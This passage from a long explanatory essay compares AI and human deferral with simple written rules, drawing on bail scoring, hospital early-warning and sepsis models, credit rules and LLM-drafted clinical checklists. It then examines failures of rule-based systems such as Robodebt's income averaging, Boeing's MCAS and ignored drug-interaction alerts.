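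Other programmes have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, and the workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gains.

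### What people may lose when they see only the hard cases

The Swedish radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read for the AI group or the standard group, so they spent much of their time reading ordinary mammograms without AI. The trial therefore can't show what would happen to radiologists who spent years seeing only the cases an AI referred to them. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could increase over time.

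Radiologists may lose their sense of what normal looks like if an AI clears the unremarkable scans, because trainees learn the range of harmless variation by reading thousands of them. Reading only difficult cases is also more tiring, which could worsen the kind of decline that Mou and colleagues describe.

Once the AI decides a type of case alone, the hospital also stops learning how well radiologists would do on those cases, so it can't tell whether the AI is still the better choice.

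Sending a random sample of the easy cases to people as well would help with both problems, but the sample has to be large. Suppose an AI wrongly clears 2 in every 1,000 scans and the hospital re-reads 200 of the cleared ones. Even if radiologists catch every miss in the sample, there is a 67% chance that it contains none, and a 45% chance if the AI's miss rate doubles. A sample of that size would give radiologists some practice with normal scans, but it wouldn't reliably reveal a failing AI.

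## Simple rules in place of AI

With deferral, the AI still decides some cases that nobody checks. An organisation that can't accept this, and can't rely on its reviewers either, can replace the AI with a written rule. The rule is usually somewhat less accurate, and researchers have measured the difference in courts, hospitals and banks.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. An expert weighs the facts about a person by judgment, while a formula combines them by fixed arithmetic. Grove and Meehl covered 136 such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula almost always did at least as well as the expert.

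*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts were more accurate in at most 5%, according to a summary that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The two were close in roughly half the studies or more. Even when accuracy is equal, a formula has the advantage of being cheap and giving the same answer for the same facts.

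The formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argued that formulas that count every fact equally also predict better than experts. One of its examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, and that later small studies reached the same conclusion.

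Equal weights can rank people in nearly the same order as the best weights. Suppose the best formula gives one fact twice the weight of another, and the two facts are unrelated and measured on the same scale. The correlation between the best total and an equally weighted one is then (2 + 1)/√(5 × 2), or about 0.95. If the best weights were 10 and 1, the correlation would fall to about 0.77, so equal weights are risky when one fact matters far more than the rest.

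### Turning a regression into a checklist

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, give a recipe for building such a rule from past cases, which they call select-regress-and-round:

1. **Select.** Start with no facts, add the one that most improves the prediction, and repeat until the rule has as many facts as people can comfortably use.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression, the type of equation behind the Mayo formula, to those facts. This gives each one a weight.
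3. **Round.** Multiply all the weights by the same number, so that the largest becomes, say, 10, and round each to the nearest whole number.

For example, if the regression gave three facts weights of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, they would be worth 10, 8 and 6 points.

Jung and colleagues applied the last two steps to bail. Their data covered 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences in a large US city, in which a judge either released the defendant without payment or set bail. They chose two facts already known to predict whether someone will miss a court date, and the regression and rounding produced this table:

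| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

The court adds a defendant's points for age to their points for missed court dates and releases anyone who scores below 10.5. A 22-year-old who has missed one court date scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the court sets bail. A 35-year-old who has missed two scores 2 + 8 = 10 and is released.

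Judges released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the two-fact rule would release 84%, and that 13.6% of all defendants would miss a court date. Per 1,000 defendants, about 150 fewer would face bail and about three more would miss court. A random forest, a learned model that combines the votes of many decision trees, used 64 facts and did almost exactly as well as the rule.

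The rule improves on judges' decisions largely because it is consistent. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others released only half. Judges released young defendants who had missed four or more court dates about as often as older defendants who had missed one.

### Estimating what would have happened

The 13.6% is partly an estimate because of the selective labels problem. Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's estimate from similar cases where they disagreed. The model assumes that detained defendants, if released, would have been as likely to miss court as released defendants with the same recorded facts. This assumption fails if judges notice something in the courtroom that isn't in the records.

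Jung and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. They first repeated the estimate for each judge. The estimate stayed between 12% and 14%, even for judges who agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time, for whom most of the outcomes were observed.

A hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release, and could also double or halve the odds of missing court, would typically have moved the estimates by half a percentage point. A trait that tripled the odds would have moved them by about one point.

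A rough calculation gives a similar result. Of every 1,000 defendants, the rule would release at least 150 whom the judge did not. If their true rate of missed appearances were ten percentage points higher than the model estimated, the overall rate would rise from 13.6% to 15.1%. The rule would still spare many people bail, but no longer with almost no increase in missed appearances. The estimates cover only missed court dates, because judges there could not legally consider whether a defendant was dangerous.

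### How much accuracy a short rule gives up

The bail rule matched the learned model, but short rules usually do somewhat worse than learned models. Researchers often compare their performance using the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with cancer, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

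Jung and colleagues tested their method on 22 public datasets, with tasks such as approving credit and diagnosing heart disease. Rules with at most five facts and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, about the same as ordinary regression using every available fact (38 on average). Random forests reached 0.92. Given one case with the outcome and one without, the rules ranked the two in the wrong order 13% of the time, about 60% more often than the random forests, at 8%.

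Jung and colleagues also derived a formula for the loss. It treats dropping facts and rounding weights as random noise added to a fuller model's scores:

AUC of the rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model)/√(1 + γ))

Φ⁻¹ is the function z from signal detection theory, Φ is its inverse, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each group. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90, the rule's AUC is 0.87 when γ is 0.25 and 0.82 when γ is 1. Rounding alone therefore does little harm. In the 22 datasets, the loss from rounding was less than one percentage point, so most of the gap had other causes, such as relationships between facts that a simple sum can't represent.

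### Searching for the best possible rule

Select-regress-and-round is a shortcut that may miss a better short rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that search for the best one.

Some of these methods produce an integer risk score, which is a points table like the one for bail. A program called SLIM looks for the whole-number weights that minimise

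share of cases decided wrongly + λ × number of facts used

plus a small term that breaks ties. The designer sets λ. At λ = 0.01, a fact earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by more than one percentage point. A later program, RiskSLIM, finds points that convert into probabilities. FasterRisk does so more quickly by keeping a shortlist of promising scores, but it doesn't guarantee the best one.

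Other methods produce a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a condition applies. A rule list for bail might look like this:

- If the defendant has missed four or more court dates, set bail.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is under 26 and has missed at least one, set bail.
- Otherwise, release.

A program called CORELS takes a set of candidate conditions and finds the best list it can build from them. It can skip most possible lists by discarding all those with a given beginning once it proves that none of them will beat the best list so far. It can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a modest number of facts about each, because the number of possible conditions grows exponentially with the number of facts.

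Extra searching doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Jung and colleagues gave SLIM up to six hours for each rule, and it averaged 86% accuracy on the 22 datasets, the same as their recipe. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a test of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, also found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

If a five-fact score is proven to be the best possible with the available facts and weights but still fits the past cases badly, the organisation needs more facts or a different kind of model.

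### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop several of these methods, argues that organisations often don't need a complex model. She starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect.

Manchanda and colleagues, who include Rudin, found 1,188 small decision trees that predicted one Texas magistrate's rulings about equally well, and 27 that did so for another.

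Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a simple model is likely to be among the good ones:

1. Many outcomes are partly random given the recorded facts. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently.
2. This noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, because they learn accidents of the old ones. Designers therefore have to choose from a simpler family of models.
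3. Within that family, many models do about equally well.
4. Simple models can closely imitate more complex ones. If the set of good models is large, it probably contains some simple ones.

Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York City manholes from repair tickets and cable records, some from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could also understand the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and make the predictions more accurate.

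Besides points tables, Rudin counts generalized additive models as simple. A generalized additive model fits a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results. Its predicted risk of reoffending can therefore fall with age and then level off, whereas in an ordinary regression the risk has to change by the same amount with each year of age.

The argument makes an equally good simple model likely but does not guarantee one, and in several comparisons the learned model did better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a learned model and 0.900 for an additive one. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) describes a readable score that predicts hospital falls much better than the tool already in use, but a learned model did even better. The readable rules in the kidney system also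 led to somewhat costlier decisions than the learned model did.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* offers a second reply, that an organisation can keep the learned model and use software to explain it. In its tests, the explanations recovered most of what a readable model would have revealed. But explanation software adds another source of error. While developing the tests, the researchers found that the obvious way to read one tool's output reversed every effect. A doctor using a points table can't make that mistake, because the table itself produces the decision.

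These gaps are small enough that an organisation should measure the difference on its own cases before assuming it needs a learned model. A gap of 0.017 might matter to a hospital that screens a million people but not to a court that handles a few hundred cases a year.

The Rashomon effect also makes it harder to justify any single rule. If 1,188 trees fit the data equally well, they may rely on different facts and classify the same defendant differently. The data can't show which tree a court should adopt, so somebody has to choose one and defend the choice. Defendants can at least see what the court chose if the rule is readable.

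### Images, speech and open questions

Rudin doesn't extend the argument to images or language, where there is much less noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so random outcomes don't limit what a complex model can learn, and neural networks dominate these tasks. Jung and colleagues likewise excluded image recognition from their 22 datasets.

How noisy an outcome looks also depends on the model's inputs. Whether a lung nodule is cancer may look largely random to a formula that uses only the patient's age, smoking history and a few measurements. The scan contains far more information, and the network that Dinnessen and colleagues tested can use it. Rudin's argument suggests that a simple formula can do about as well as any other model given the same few facts, but those facts may not be enough.

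A rule can still help with a scan if a person first turns the image into facts. To use the Fleischner table, for example, a radiologist must find and measure the nodule. If the radiologist overlooks it, nobody consults the table. The decision is then based on a rule, but a person still does the hardest part of the work.

Simple rules are also hard to apply to speech and free text. By listening to callers, call workers in Allegheny County learned things that no database field recorded. A checklist could include an item for whether the caller sounded frightened, but the answer would depend on the worker's judgment.

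Open-ended diagnosis is even harder to replace with simple rules. A points table covers one question chosen in advance, such as whether a nodule needs another scan. A patient with a fever and a rash could have any of hundreds of conditions, and a doctor has to suspect one of them before choosing a table. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 could list and compare possible diagnoses, and no short list of conditions could replace that ability.

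### Early-warning scores against learned models

Hospitals provide a direct test of rules against learned models. Nurses have long used point scores to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds points for abnormal breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, and a nurse can work it out without a computer. Software companies now sell learned models for the same purpose.

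*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven US hospital campuses. In 16,693 of the stays, the patient died on an ordinary ward or was moved from one to intensive care. The table shows five of the scores and leaves out an update of NEWS, which did about as well as the original. The alert counts use a moderate-risk cut-off, which the researchers matched as closely as they could across the scores.

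| Score | Type | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS, another early-warning score | Points | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

Switching from NEWS to the Epic index would have produced more alerts and missed more patients. Switching to eCART would have flagged almost as many deteriorations with 36% fewer alerts, leaving staff about 24 fewer patients a day to check across the seven campuses.

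Some of the researchers have ties to AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports a similar gap, with AUCs of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS.

The evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is less direct. The first Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, but hospitals couldn't read the formula because Epic kept it secret. The model missed two-thirds of cases in one independent evaluation. In other evaluations, its AUC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than random guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

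The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a learned model that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged went on to develop sepsis.

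Wong and colleagues didn't test a points score such as NEWS. *NEWS, SIRS and qSOFA criteria for predicting sepsis* reports an AUC for NEWS of 0.74 among Chinese emergency patients and 0.69 in a US database. That suggests the new Epic model is better than NEWS, but the studies covered different patients, and Wong and colleagues excluded some of the people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving.

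A crude rule can help if staff act on it, and better prediction doesn't automatically save more patients. The qSOFA score checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. In poorer countries it catches only about 51% of sepsis cases, according to *Sepsis screening tools in resource-limited settings*.

Yet a randomised trial on 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia found that the rule reduced deaths. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the wards introduced it at different times, and an alert went to the nurse and doctor for any patient with at least two of the three signs. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports results for 60,055 patients. Within 12 hours of an alert, staff were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids as on wards without screening. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with screening. The trial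 compared the rule with no screening, so it can't show whether a learned model would have saved more lives.

### Shortening a credit rule

A formula can be too long for anyone to use even when every part of it is visible. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) starts with an equation that predicts loan defaults from 42 facts and shortens it in stages. It does the same for three other financial datasets. The table below covers the loans and two of the other datasets.

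Accuracy was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, an alternative to the usual AUC that suits rare events. It is 1 for a perfect scoring system and roughly the share of cases that are positive for one that does no better than chance.

| Version | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 0.647 | 0.380 |
| Fewer facts | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.377 |
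| Fewer facts, equal weights | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.381 |
| Points for yes-or-no conditions | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.303 |
| Count of yes-or-no conditions | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.334 |
| Useless score | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.221 |

Cutting the loan equation from 42 facts to seven hardly worsened its predictions. Using equal weights, as Dawes recommended, did no harm on two of the datasets but made predictions much worse on the third, where the original weights differed widely.

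The largest losses came from turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions. Lumadjeng and colleagues split most facts at the median, so a borrower just above the median time since the last payment got the same points as one who hadn't paid for years. They did this to isolate the effect, and a well-designed table would lose less. The bail table, for example, divides age into five bands.

A more basic limitation of the loan rule is that six of its seven facts, such as the interest received so far, exist only after the lender has paid out the money. The rule could help a bank monitor its existing loans, but not decide whom to lend to.

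Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked 34 people from finance and AI research which version they would use, without showing them the accuracy figures. The finance group most often chose the equal-weights version (57% of choices), while the AI researchers preferred the points and counts (72%), which were much less accurate on the two datasets they saw. A bank that picks the rule its staff find easiest should therefore check how much accuracy it would give up.

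### Checklists that a language model drafts

Language models can also help write the rules. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) presents AgentScore, a system that produces medical checklists in which each item counts for one point. GPT-5 proposes conditions after seeing a description of the data and summary statistics, but no individual patient's records. Ordinary software then tests each condition on patient data and discards any that predict poorly or largely duplicate another. A second AI agent rejects conditions that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist, which the software tests again.

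One result is a checklist for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis, based partly on how much air a patient can blow out in one second. A patient gets one point for each of these:

- lung function at least 15% below the best of the past five years
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected value
- lung function at or below 30% of the expected value
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home

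A patient with two points is at high risk. A patient at 28% of the expected value meets the second and third conditions, which is enough to be at high risk. A patient at 45% needs one more point to reach that level.

On eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore's checklists averaged an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Ordinary logistic regression, which needs a calculator, reached 0.72. When a language model wrote the checklists without testing on data, the average was only 0.59, so a hospital shouldn't adopt a checklist just because a chatbot's suggestions sound medically sensible.

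Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues didn't compare the checklists with a complex learned model, and they don't expect checklists to outperform one consistently. They also note that AgentScore can find only patterns that the language model proposes. But AgentScore uses the language model only before any patient is involved, so a hospital committee can spend a week checking four conditions, whereas a doctor reviewing an AI's recommendations has to check each one for new errors.

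## How rule-based systems fail

Several failures of rule-based systems are well documented, and in most of them the faulty rule was short enough to explain in a few lines. These cases test the argument, often made by supporters of written rules, that such rules are safer than learned models because people can read them, notice a fault and fix it.

### A wrong rule applied to everyone

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used simple arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, describes the method in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces:

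1. The department took the wages that an employer had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for a whole year.
2. If that figure didn't match the income the person had reported while on benefits, it asked the person to explain the difference.
3. If the person didn't reply, agreed with the figure or couldn't explain the difference, it divided the wages evenly across the fortnights in the period.
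4. It recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the average were the person's real income, and demanded the difference back, often with a 10% penalty.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so the third step was wrong for anyone whose income varied.

Suppose a single person earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year (all amounts in Australian dollars), then lost the job and lived on unemployment benefit for the other half. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) lists the full benefit as $538.80 a fortnight. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. This person earned nothing while on the benefit, so was entitled to the full amount.

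The averaging rule divides the $13,000 in wages by 26 and gets an income of $500 in every fortnight. It would therefore cut each payment by

0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (500 − 254) = $222.60

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $2,893.80, and the penalty raises it to $3,183.18. The person owes nothing.

Very few people who received both earnings and benefits had the steady income that the rule assumed. In an analysis of government data in Austaxpolicy, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The highest share for any benefit was 5% to 10%, for parenting payments.

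Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, started full-time study partway through a financial year in which she also worked at a café. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the department averaged her $24,811 in wages to $949.05 a fortnight and demanded $2,924.28 plus a penalty of $291.10. After she sued, it asked her employer and her bank for records. Six weeks later, it had calculated that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others.

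The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that victims received about $112 million in 2022 from a first settlement, and that a court approved another $475 million in June 2026. Some victims went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

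The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, one had intentionally misled officials in another department who were preparing the proposal, and in 2017, the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

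### A rule that relied on one sensor

A reasonable rule can also do harm when its input is wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the plane seemed close to stalling. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the tail to push the nose down. It did so again a few seconds later if the reading was still too high. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

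In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In their official report, Indonesian investigators blamed a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilots' training and reporting, and failures in how Boeing and the US regulator had checked the design (summarised in Bellamy, 2019). Investigators traced the bad readings to a replacement sensor that wasn't properly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

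The same plane had nearly crashed the day before. The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that the sensor's 21-degree error set off MCAS on that flight too. Boeing hadn't told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew didn't know why the nose kept dropping. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, seems to have been crucial in helping them recover.

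Boeing relied on pilots as the safeguard and followed official guidance that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board, and regulators grounded the model. A US House committee blamed both crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the regulator, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

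Checking a second sensor would have made MCAS much less likely to misfire. Suppose a sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. With one sensor, MCAS misfires that often. If it acts only when both sensors give a high reading, and they fail independently, it misfires on one flight in 10 billion. The true rate would be higher, because one maintenance mistake or a flock of birds can affect both sensors. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors, shuts itself off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle gets too high.

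### Warnings that people stop reading

Hospital prescribing software contains many simple rules, such as "if the patient takes warfarin, warn before anyone prescribes aspirin". Doctors can understand such a rule at a glance, but they dismiss most of these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports override rates of up to 90% and lists low clinical relevance and poor visual design among the reasons.

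Many of the software's warnings are trivial, so a high override rate doesn't show that doctors are making mistakes. At one large medical centre, the software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered.

Suppose doctors there overrode 42 of the 48 alerts, which is close to the median rate. Even if they dismissed all four important alerts, 38 of their 42 overrides (90%) would have been appropriate. A hospital that measured only this percentage could be reassured even though its doctors had missed every important alert. It also needs to know how many important alerts they followed.

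Differences in how doctors respond to serious and mild warnings are a better sign of whether they are still reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined 101,492 allergy warnings from 2023, of which staff overrode 98.9%. They overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Some of those patients may have taken the drug safely since the allergy was recorded, but such a small difference suggests that staff were dismissing warnings out of habit.

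Doctors treated a narrower warning more selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The published counts imply that they accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no earlier record of taking this kind of painkiller, but 40% for those with one. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug would do so again.

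A hospital can also make some warnings impossible to skip. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The three levels covered different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making an alert mandatory. The 97% figure also doesn't show that the mandatory alerts were right, and a doctor can't easily ignore one that is wrong.

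### Gaps, interactions and upkeep

Rules also misfire in situations that their designers didn't plan for. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several examples from one hospital system. One alert reminds staff to check the medicines a patient was taking at home. It was designed for cases where the pharmacist has already done their part, so it misfires whenever a doctor opens the form first. Another prompts nurses about suicide risk based on the patient's long-term list of diagnoses instead of the reason for the current admission.

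Rules that look reasonable one at a time can also do harm in combination. Amato had moved house in 2014, and nothing required her to tell the department because she was no longer receiving benefits. In 2017 it sent a registered letter to her old address, and the post office recorded a delivery. The department's procedures then led to the following:

- She didn't reply within 28 days, so an officer reviewed her case.
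- Two phone calls went unanswered, so the officer applied the averaged wages.
- She hadn't supplied any information, so the officer added the penalty.
- She hadn't paid or arranged to pay, so the government took her tax refund of $1,709.87.

She found out from her accountant in January 2019. The court documents set out each of these steps clearly, but none allowed for the possibility that she had never seen the letter.

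Such combinations multiply as a system grows. In the 1980s many companies built expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. One of the best known, XCON, chose the parts for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year because the products did. A four-item checklist has six pairs of rules that could conflict, while XCON had about 19 million. An engineer could read any one XCON rule, but nobody could check by reading that a new rule would work with all the others.

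People can overlook a fault in even a simple rule because it has been used for a long time. Before Robodebt, Australian benefits staff used a related method called income apportionment. When someone's payslip didn't line up with the benefit fortnight, staff spread the pay across two or more fortnights, which the law didn't allow. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* gives an example in which this turned a correct payment of $526.50 over two fortnights into $463.80, creating a false debt of $62.70.

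Officials have traced the practice back to at least 1991, but they can't establish when or why it began. The agencies noticed the problem only in October 2020. By then it could have affected 5.3 million debts, worth $4.3 billion and owed by 2.9 million people.

### What readability bought

| Rule | Who could read it | First clear sign of the fault | When it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt averaging | Officials, but not most people who got a bill | Late 2014, before launch | November 2019 |
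| MCAS | Boeing, but not pilots | October 2018 | November 2020, when US regulators cleared a new version |
| Income apportionment | Benefits staff | October 2020, after at least 29 years | December 2020, when the law changed |

Robodebt's flaw was easy to find because its rules were readable. The government's lawyers identified it before the scheme started, and welfare groups described it publicly within months of the full launch in September 2016. But the people who received bills couldn't check the calculation, because the notices didn't explain it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

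Reviewers who read the rule could also miss what was wrong with it. The Ombudsman examined the scheme's rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected the law, after officials had given him a false account of the earlier legal advice. From 2016, a tribunal that hears benefit appeals doubted the averaged debts in 431 cases but accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department corrected the debts in the cases it lost but kept using averaging. Because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, other people with the same problem couldn't easily cite them.

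Being able to read the rule helped most once the government had to admit the fault. In 2019 its most senior legal adviser concluded that averaged wages alone couldn't prove a debt, and the Federal Court declared the same in Amato's case. That principle undermined every debt based only on averaging, so people didn't have to win hundreds of thousands of separate cases.

A learned model would probably have made this harder. If the department had trained one on its past reviews to estimate each person's debt, it might well have been more accurate than averaging, because it could have learned that students often work for only part of a year. Amato could still have used her pay records to show that its estimate of her debt was wrong, but that would have proved only that the model had made one mistake. An auditor who checked a random sample could have estimated how many of the other debts were wrong,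 but not which ones. Lawyers could still have challenged the whole scheme without inspecting the model, by arguing that a prediction isn't proof of a debt.

A rule's past decisions can be hard to correct even after its fault is found. To recalculate an apportioned debt, officials need to know what a person earned in particular fortnights, often from payslips that no longer exist. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports a government sample in which 64% of people had been charged too much and 29% too little. Instead of recalculating every debt, the government drafted a law to validate the old calculations retrospectively, according to the Parliament of Australia, and offered payments of up to $600. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* (2026) gives people until January 2027 to apply.

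With MCAS, engineers could trace the recorded sensor reading through the rule to the movement of the tail. Boeing and the US regulator warned airlines about the danger within ten days of the first crash, but this did not prevent the second. A learned controller that relied on the same sensor could have failed in the same way. Investigators could have reproduced the fault by replaying the flight data through it, but they would have found it harder to show that a repair covered every similar case.

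Drug warnings are the easiest of these rules to repair. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75%. A hospital can also switch off one bad warning without changing the others. Retraining a learned model to stop one kind of false alarm might change its other warnings too, so the hospital would have to test them all again.

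### The rule or the missing people?

Robodebt used a wrong rule and removed the staff who might have caught its errors, and these two changes did different kinds of harm. Before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with reported income for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when they couldn't resolve a difference. At its full launch, Robodebt sent 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaged income.

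IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did". But putting a person back into the process wasn't enough. An officer who handled Amato's case in 2018 checked her file and phoned her twice. Under the instructions, the officer could rely on the income she had originally reported only if she confirmed it in a conversation, and the averaged figure was acceptable if nobody could reach her. The instructions didn't include asking her employer, which later helped to reveal the true figure of $1.48.

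Staff applied income apportionment, an unlawful method, for decades even though they worked from individual payslips. Anderson (2023) found in *Accountability in Action* that three years after the agencies learned of the problem, they still couldn't tell how many people it had affected. Human involvement may have kept individual errors smaller than Robodebt's, since staff usually spread a payslip over a few fortnights rather than a whole year. It didn't reveal that the rule was wrong, because staff were checking whether they had followed the rule, not whether it was right.

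The department could have found Robodebt's fault without a lawyer by testing the averages against files its officers had already checked by hand. If no more than one person in ten had a steady income, the average would have been wrong for at least some fortnights in about 90 of every 100 files with earnings. The same test would work on a learned model, because it compares a system's answers with verified ones and doesn't require anyone to trace how the system reached its answers.

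## Fixed limits around a learned model

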